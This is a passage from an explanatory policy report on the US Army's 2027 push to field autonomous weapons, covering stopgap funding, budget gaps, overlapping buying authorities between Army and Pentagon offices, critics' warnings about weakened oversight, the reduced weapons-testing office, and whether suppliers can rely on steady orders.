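The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. Commanders already answer for artillery barrages they order without controlling where each shell lands. But artillery officers know roughly how far shells scatter, because generations of gunners have measured it. Commanders can fairly take responsibility for an autonomous weapon only if they have similar knowledge of how often it is wrong and in what conditions. The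 Army has not published such figures for any of the machines in these trials.

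## What could delay or weaken the plan?

The Army began fiscal 2027 without a budget for the year. Congress had passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps the government running at roughly the previous year's spending level. Hadley (2026) reports in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that this one freezes Pentagon spending through 11 December. Telle signed his memo on the first day of the freeze, during which the Army could start very little new work.

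### What temporary funding does to a new programme

Under a continuing resolution, an agency can normally continue last year's work. It can't start new programmes or increase production unless Congress writes in an exception. Suppose an Army robot project received $20 million in fiscal 2026 and is due to get $100 million in 2027. Over the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, the Army could spend about $4 million on it, compared with about $20 million at the 2027 rate. A project that had no money in 2026 would get nothing.

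Before the financial year began, the Space Force put its 2027 programme starts on hold until December, according to *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding* (Williams, 2026). The same general rule applies to the Army.

Losing 72 days is tolerable, since that is only about a tenth of the two years the Army has to field its priority systems, but a long extension would be much worse. Cohen (2026) reports in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators ended the weekend of 5 and 6 December without a deal, and that officials were discussing extra money for munitions that another stopgap might include. The Pentagon's comptroller wanted $45 billion for munitions. In fiscal 2025 the military spent a whole year under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.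 Another full-year resolution would use up half of the Army's two years.

The start of fiscal 2028, the first year whose budget request can reflect the memo, may matter more. If Congress again passes only temporary funding until mid-December, any programme new in that request will have less than ten months to sign a contract, take delivery and get machines to a unit. A company might manage that with a small drone it already makes, but is unlikely to do so with an ocean-going supply boat.

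The Army can avoid part of this problem because much of the work isn't new. It chose contractors for breaching and supply robots before fiscal 2027 began, and it ordered the PERCH drone launchers through an existing contract. Projects like these can continue at last year's rate, which may be enough for a first batch of machines but would not be enough to equip every unit of a given kind.

### How much money there will be

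President Trump wants about $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027. His request relies partly on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by a simple majority. Most available drone figures cover the whole Pentagon.

| Budget figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, before the 2027 request | About $226 million | One Pentagon group that works on drones for all the services |
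| The same group, 2027 request | About $54 billion | As above |
| All drone and counter-drone lines, 2027 request | About $74 billion | Whole Pentagon |
| Drones and counter-drone systems, Senate bill for 2027 | $6.2 billion | Whole Pentagon, spread across the services |
| Army procurement, Senate bill for 2027 | $61.3 billion | All Army equipment, most of it crewed or carried |
| Army research and development, Senate bill for 2027 | $19.4 billion | All Army research |

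The request figures come from the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, and the Senate figures from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. None of these figures separates out the Army's autonomous systems. The Senate summary's highlights for the Army include helicopters, missile-defence software and $150 million for extra Coyote drone interceptors, but no ground robots or boats. Ground vehicles were also a small part of the previous year's request, at $210 million of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for autonomy across all the services in fiscal 2026.

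The Senate's $6.2 billion and the Pentagon's $74 billion may not cover exactly the same programmes, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Much of the missing money seems to have depended on reconciliation. In late October, *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) still listed a reconciliation bill among the business Congress had to consider after the midterm elections. A month later, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for one and expected a total nearer $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

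The senators who wrote the smaller figure distrust one-time money, but they don't oppose drones. They added $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group to put more of its work into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee points out that a continuing resolution does not extend programmes funded through reconciliation. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after the law passed. A supplier deciding whether to build a factory would probably prefer modest funding every year to a large sum that may not be repeated.

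The Army could also afford a first set of units with far less than $54 billion. Half of one per cent of the Senate's figure for Army procurement, about $300 million, would buy a lot of converted trucks and small drones. But Congress funds the Army line by line, and the Army generally needs its permission to move large sums between budget lines. To equip autonomous units across the whole Army, it would have to include the cost in its own budget request and cut something else.

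### What Congress may do about the commands

Spending bills provide the money, while a separate annual defence bill sets policy and can create commands. In June, three months before Hegseth's speech at Quantico, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of that bill that would create a four-star command for robotic warfare, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). This went further than Hegseth's request in April, when he told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" inside an existing combatant command.

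The committee's version is not law, and negotiators from the two chambers can drop any part of it. They had not released the final text by the end of Sunday 6 December. Cohen reports that Representative Salud Carbajal, a California Democrat, expected it on Monday 7 December.

If the negotiators keep the provision and the bill passes, AUTOWARCOM will have its legal basis more than nine months before its target date of 1 October 2027. If they drop it, the next defence bill will probably come too late, since Congress usually finishes these bills in December. Hegseth could then delegate powers he already has, as the Project Agincourt memo suggests, or go back to the smaller command he described in April. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by 3 January lapses.

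In the memo, West and Strasiser gave themselves until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's buying powers, but members may have finished this year's bill by then. Even if the bill creates the command, it may leave out some of the powers that Hegseth wants for it.

FASCOM already exists, so it doesn't depend on any of these votes, but it needs lawmakers' goodwill to get money. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, and the Army could suffer from disputes that are mostly about other issues.

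### Who may buy what

Telle's memo gives the Army's autonomy executive sole authority over buying the Army's priority systems. But on 29 June, three months earlier, Hegseth had given much of the same authority to an official outside the Army, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The Department of War memo ranks this manager above everyone except the secretary and deputy secretary on purchases of uncrewed systems. It orders the Army, Navy and Air Force secretaries to carry out their purchases as the manager directs, as far as the law allows. The Army executive's authority can therefore be "sole" only within the Army.

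| Office or official | Role in buying | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FASCOM | Works out what Army units need and how they would use it | Does not sign production contracts |
| Army portfolio acquisition executive for autonomy | Plans money and contracts for the Army's priority systems | Must follow the Pentagon manager's direction on most of them |
| Pentagon portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Directs budgets, sets technical standards, decides when a machine is ready for mass production, and can stop its fielding | Has no power over current major programmes or over how forces fight |
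| AUTOWARCOM | Would do some of its own buying | Does not exist yet |
| Deputy secretary of defense | Settles disputes over drone budgets | Answers to the secretary |

Suppose FASCOM decides that a breaching company needs twelve mine-clearing robots, and the Army executive wants to start production in 2027. The Pentagon manager has to agree that the robot is ready for mass production, and he may want the Army to spend the money on drone interceptors instead. If the secretary of the Army objects, the deputy defense secretary decides. A year later, AUTOWARCOM might buy a different robot for the same job.

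The Pentagon manager's authority also has odd limits. It covers ground robots, boats, software for directing groups of machines, and drones up to Group 3, but not heavier drones such as the Army's Gray Eagle. A unit that pairs helicopters with drones could therefore have small drones that he controls and large ones that he doesn't. He also governs all the military's online drone marketplaces and is to merge them into one, presumably including the Army's.

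He can also set joint technical standards, which could help Operation Jailbreak's work spread to the other services. But if those standards differ from the Army's, companies that have just opened their interfaces for the Army may have to adapt them again.

The overlap between the manager and AUTOWARCOM is less of a problem for now because the same people are responsible for both. Hegseth said at Quantico that West and Strasiser would run the portfolio manager's office while preparing the new command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The overlap could become more of a problem when AUTOWARCOM gets a permanent commander, who may not want someone else choosing the command's equipment. The arrangement also complicates the Army's right of appeal. Under the June memo, the manager reports to the deputy secretary, who settles budget disputes,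 but West and Strasiser now report directly to Hegseth, so the deputy may hesitate to overrule them.

Supporters of the Pentagon manager can point to the years when each service bought its own drones and none bought many. The June memo argues that adversaries together make millions of uncrewed systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them in quantity. It also gives the service secretaries seats on a board that advises the manager.

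The Army makes a similar case for its own executives. Each will have a contracting official on staff who can award contracts quickly. Brent Ingraham, the assistant secretary for acquisition, says in the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster* that a "single, accountable leader" will speed up decisions. The argument is reasonable, but the Army and the Pentagon have each used it to put a different leader in charge of many of the same machines.

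FASCOM has less power to speed up buying than some coverage implied. *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* (Myers, 2026) presents faster buying as one of the command's aims. FASCOM can shorten the work before a purchase by deciding sooner what a unit needs and dropping requirements that add little, but it can't settle who approves the contract.

The quickest remedy would be to publish a list of the Army programmes that come under the Pentagon manager. The June memo requires him to identify them within 90 days of his appointment. If the 90 days began with Hegseth's speech on 30 September, the list is due on 29 December.

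### Warnings of waste

The harshest criticism of the October plans concerns the joint command, AUTOWARCOM. In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, an article for The Intercept, Turse (2026) writes that the command's buying powers are "specifically designed to thwart effective oversight". A former Pentagon official told him to "expect a fiasco financially". Gabe Murphy, of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, said that by Hegseth's "own admission" the command's purpose was to cut out oversight by sending untested autonomous weapons into combat.

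That goes further than Hegseth's reported remarks. He suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible, and he wants decisions and money closer to frontline units. Battlefield testing could mean giving troops weapons that nobody has tested properly, or adding a last round of testing after the usual ones. The directive on autonomous weapons still requires realistic tests before fielding. Hegseth's office didn't answer The Intercept's questions, so it is unclear which he intends.

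A second former official had almost the opposite worry, that inertia and resistance inside the Pentagon would defeat the whole effort. Both dangers could be real, since a command can waste money on its own purchases while the services stall on everything else.

Little of this criticism applies directly to the Army. FASCOM did not gain its own buying powers, and the Army's new executive works within the existing acquisition system. The Army's main link to the criticism is Anduril, whose command software was central to Operation Jailbreak. Bot Mutiny, summarising Turse's article, says Anduril signed an Army deal this year for commercial information technology that could be worth up to $20 billion. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, is also leading Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future warfare, with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich. Turse sees a conflict of interest, because a study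 that recommends more autonomy could increase demand for Anduril's products.

The $20 billion is the most the Army could spend, not what it has spent, and the study can't award contracts. People who build autonomous systems also know things about them that officials don't. The conflict of interest would still matter if the Army took its list of needs from the study and then bought from the company whose founder helped write the study. Having Anduril's software compete against a rival's would be a good safeguard, and the Army's open interfaces are supposed to make that easier.

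### Who checks that the machines work

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge whether weapons worked under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's government staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

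The June 2026 memo makes the loss more important. It has the portfolio manager, whose job is to get drones into service quickly, oversee their operational tests and decide when they are ready for mass production. He is therefore under pressure to deliver a machine and also responsible for judging whether it is good enough. He can stop a system from being fielded and must report test results to the deputy secretary each quarter, but both depend on his willingness to find fault with his own portfolio.

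A fair counterargument is that the test office concentrated on large programmes, so it might never have examined many cheap drones and robots. A year-long test is also of limited use for a machine whose software changes every week. The Army's experimental units could give better evidence than a single formal test, since their soldiers would use the machines for months in bad weather.

That works only if someone outside the unit and the buying office collects the results. Published accounts of the Army's trials contain few failure rates, and a smaller test office is less able to ask for them. One person could record how often each robot stopped, and why, at very little cost.

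### Whether companies can rely on the Army

LaNeve assured industry that the Army was "not walking away from modernization", but that promise doesn't commit the Army to any particular machine. At the time, according to Sampson, the Army was aligning its purchases, units and training with new guidance called "How the Army Fights". Companies had reason to worry, because new guidance can mean new orders for some of them and cancelled orders for others.

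The Army's frequent reorganizations give companies reason to be cautious. It made five major changes to the structure of its forces between 2000 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026), and began another in 2025. As part of the latest change, Army leaders announced that they would stop buying Humvees and Gray Eagle drones. Seventeen months later, AM General was exhibiting a robot built on the Humvee's chassis. The robot's main advantage is its familiar parts, and that advantage will fade if the Army buys no more Humvees.

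As part of the same 2025 reorganisation, Hegseth ordered the Army to put uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026, a deadline much like Telle's. A few dozen quadcopters per division could technically satisfy the order. The Congressional Research Service lists "measures of effectiveness" among the questions Congress may want to ask about the reorganisation, and the same question applies to FASCOM. Businesses and lawmakers would learn more from a target such as twelve working robots in each breaching company than from another date.

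The Senate Appropriations Committee wants the services to stop changing their budget requests dramatically from year to year. It argues that consistent budgets are the surest way to show industry that demand will last. This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's wish to change equipment as quickly as the enemy adapts. A five-year order for one drone keeps a factory open but may leave the Army with drones that no longer work against the enemy's jammers. A sensible compromise would be to keep total spending steady and let the models change, so that companies know the Army will buy drones every year, but not which ones. The committee itself warns against multiyear contracts for immature designs.

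LaNeve's promise will be easier to judge when the fiscal 2028 request comes out, normally in February. Project Meridian is due to finish around 28 January and could give the Pentagon another set of priorities.

Steady orders would also help with parts. Under a presidential order from June 2025, the Pentagon is to buy drones made in the United States, so the Army can't just import the cheapest ones. Its suppliers need American production lines, or at least trustworthy ones, and the June 2026 memo makes another Pentagon official responsible for protecting drone supply chains from infiltration. The portfolio manager can also ask Hegseth to give a drone programme a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the government's system for defence orders. Suppliers then have to fill that programme's orders before lower-rated ones. The rating doesn't increase a factory's capacity, however, and if every service's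 drones get it, the Army's orders will have no priority over the others.
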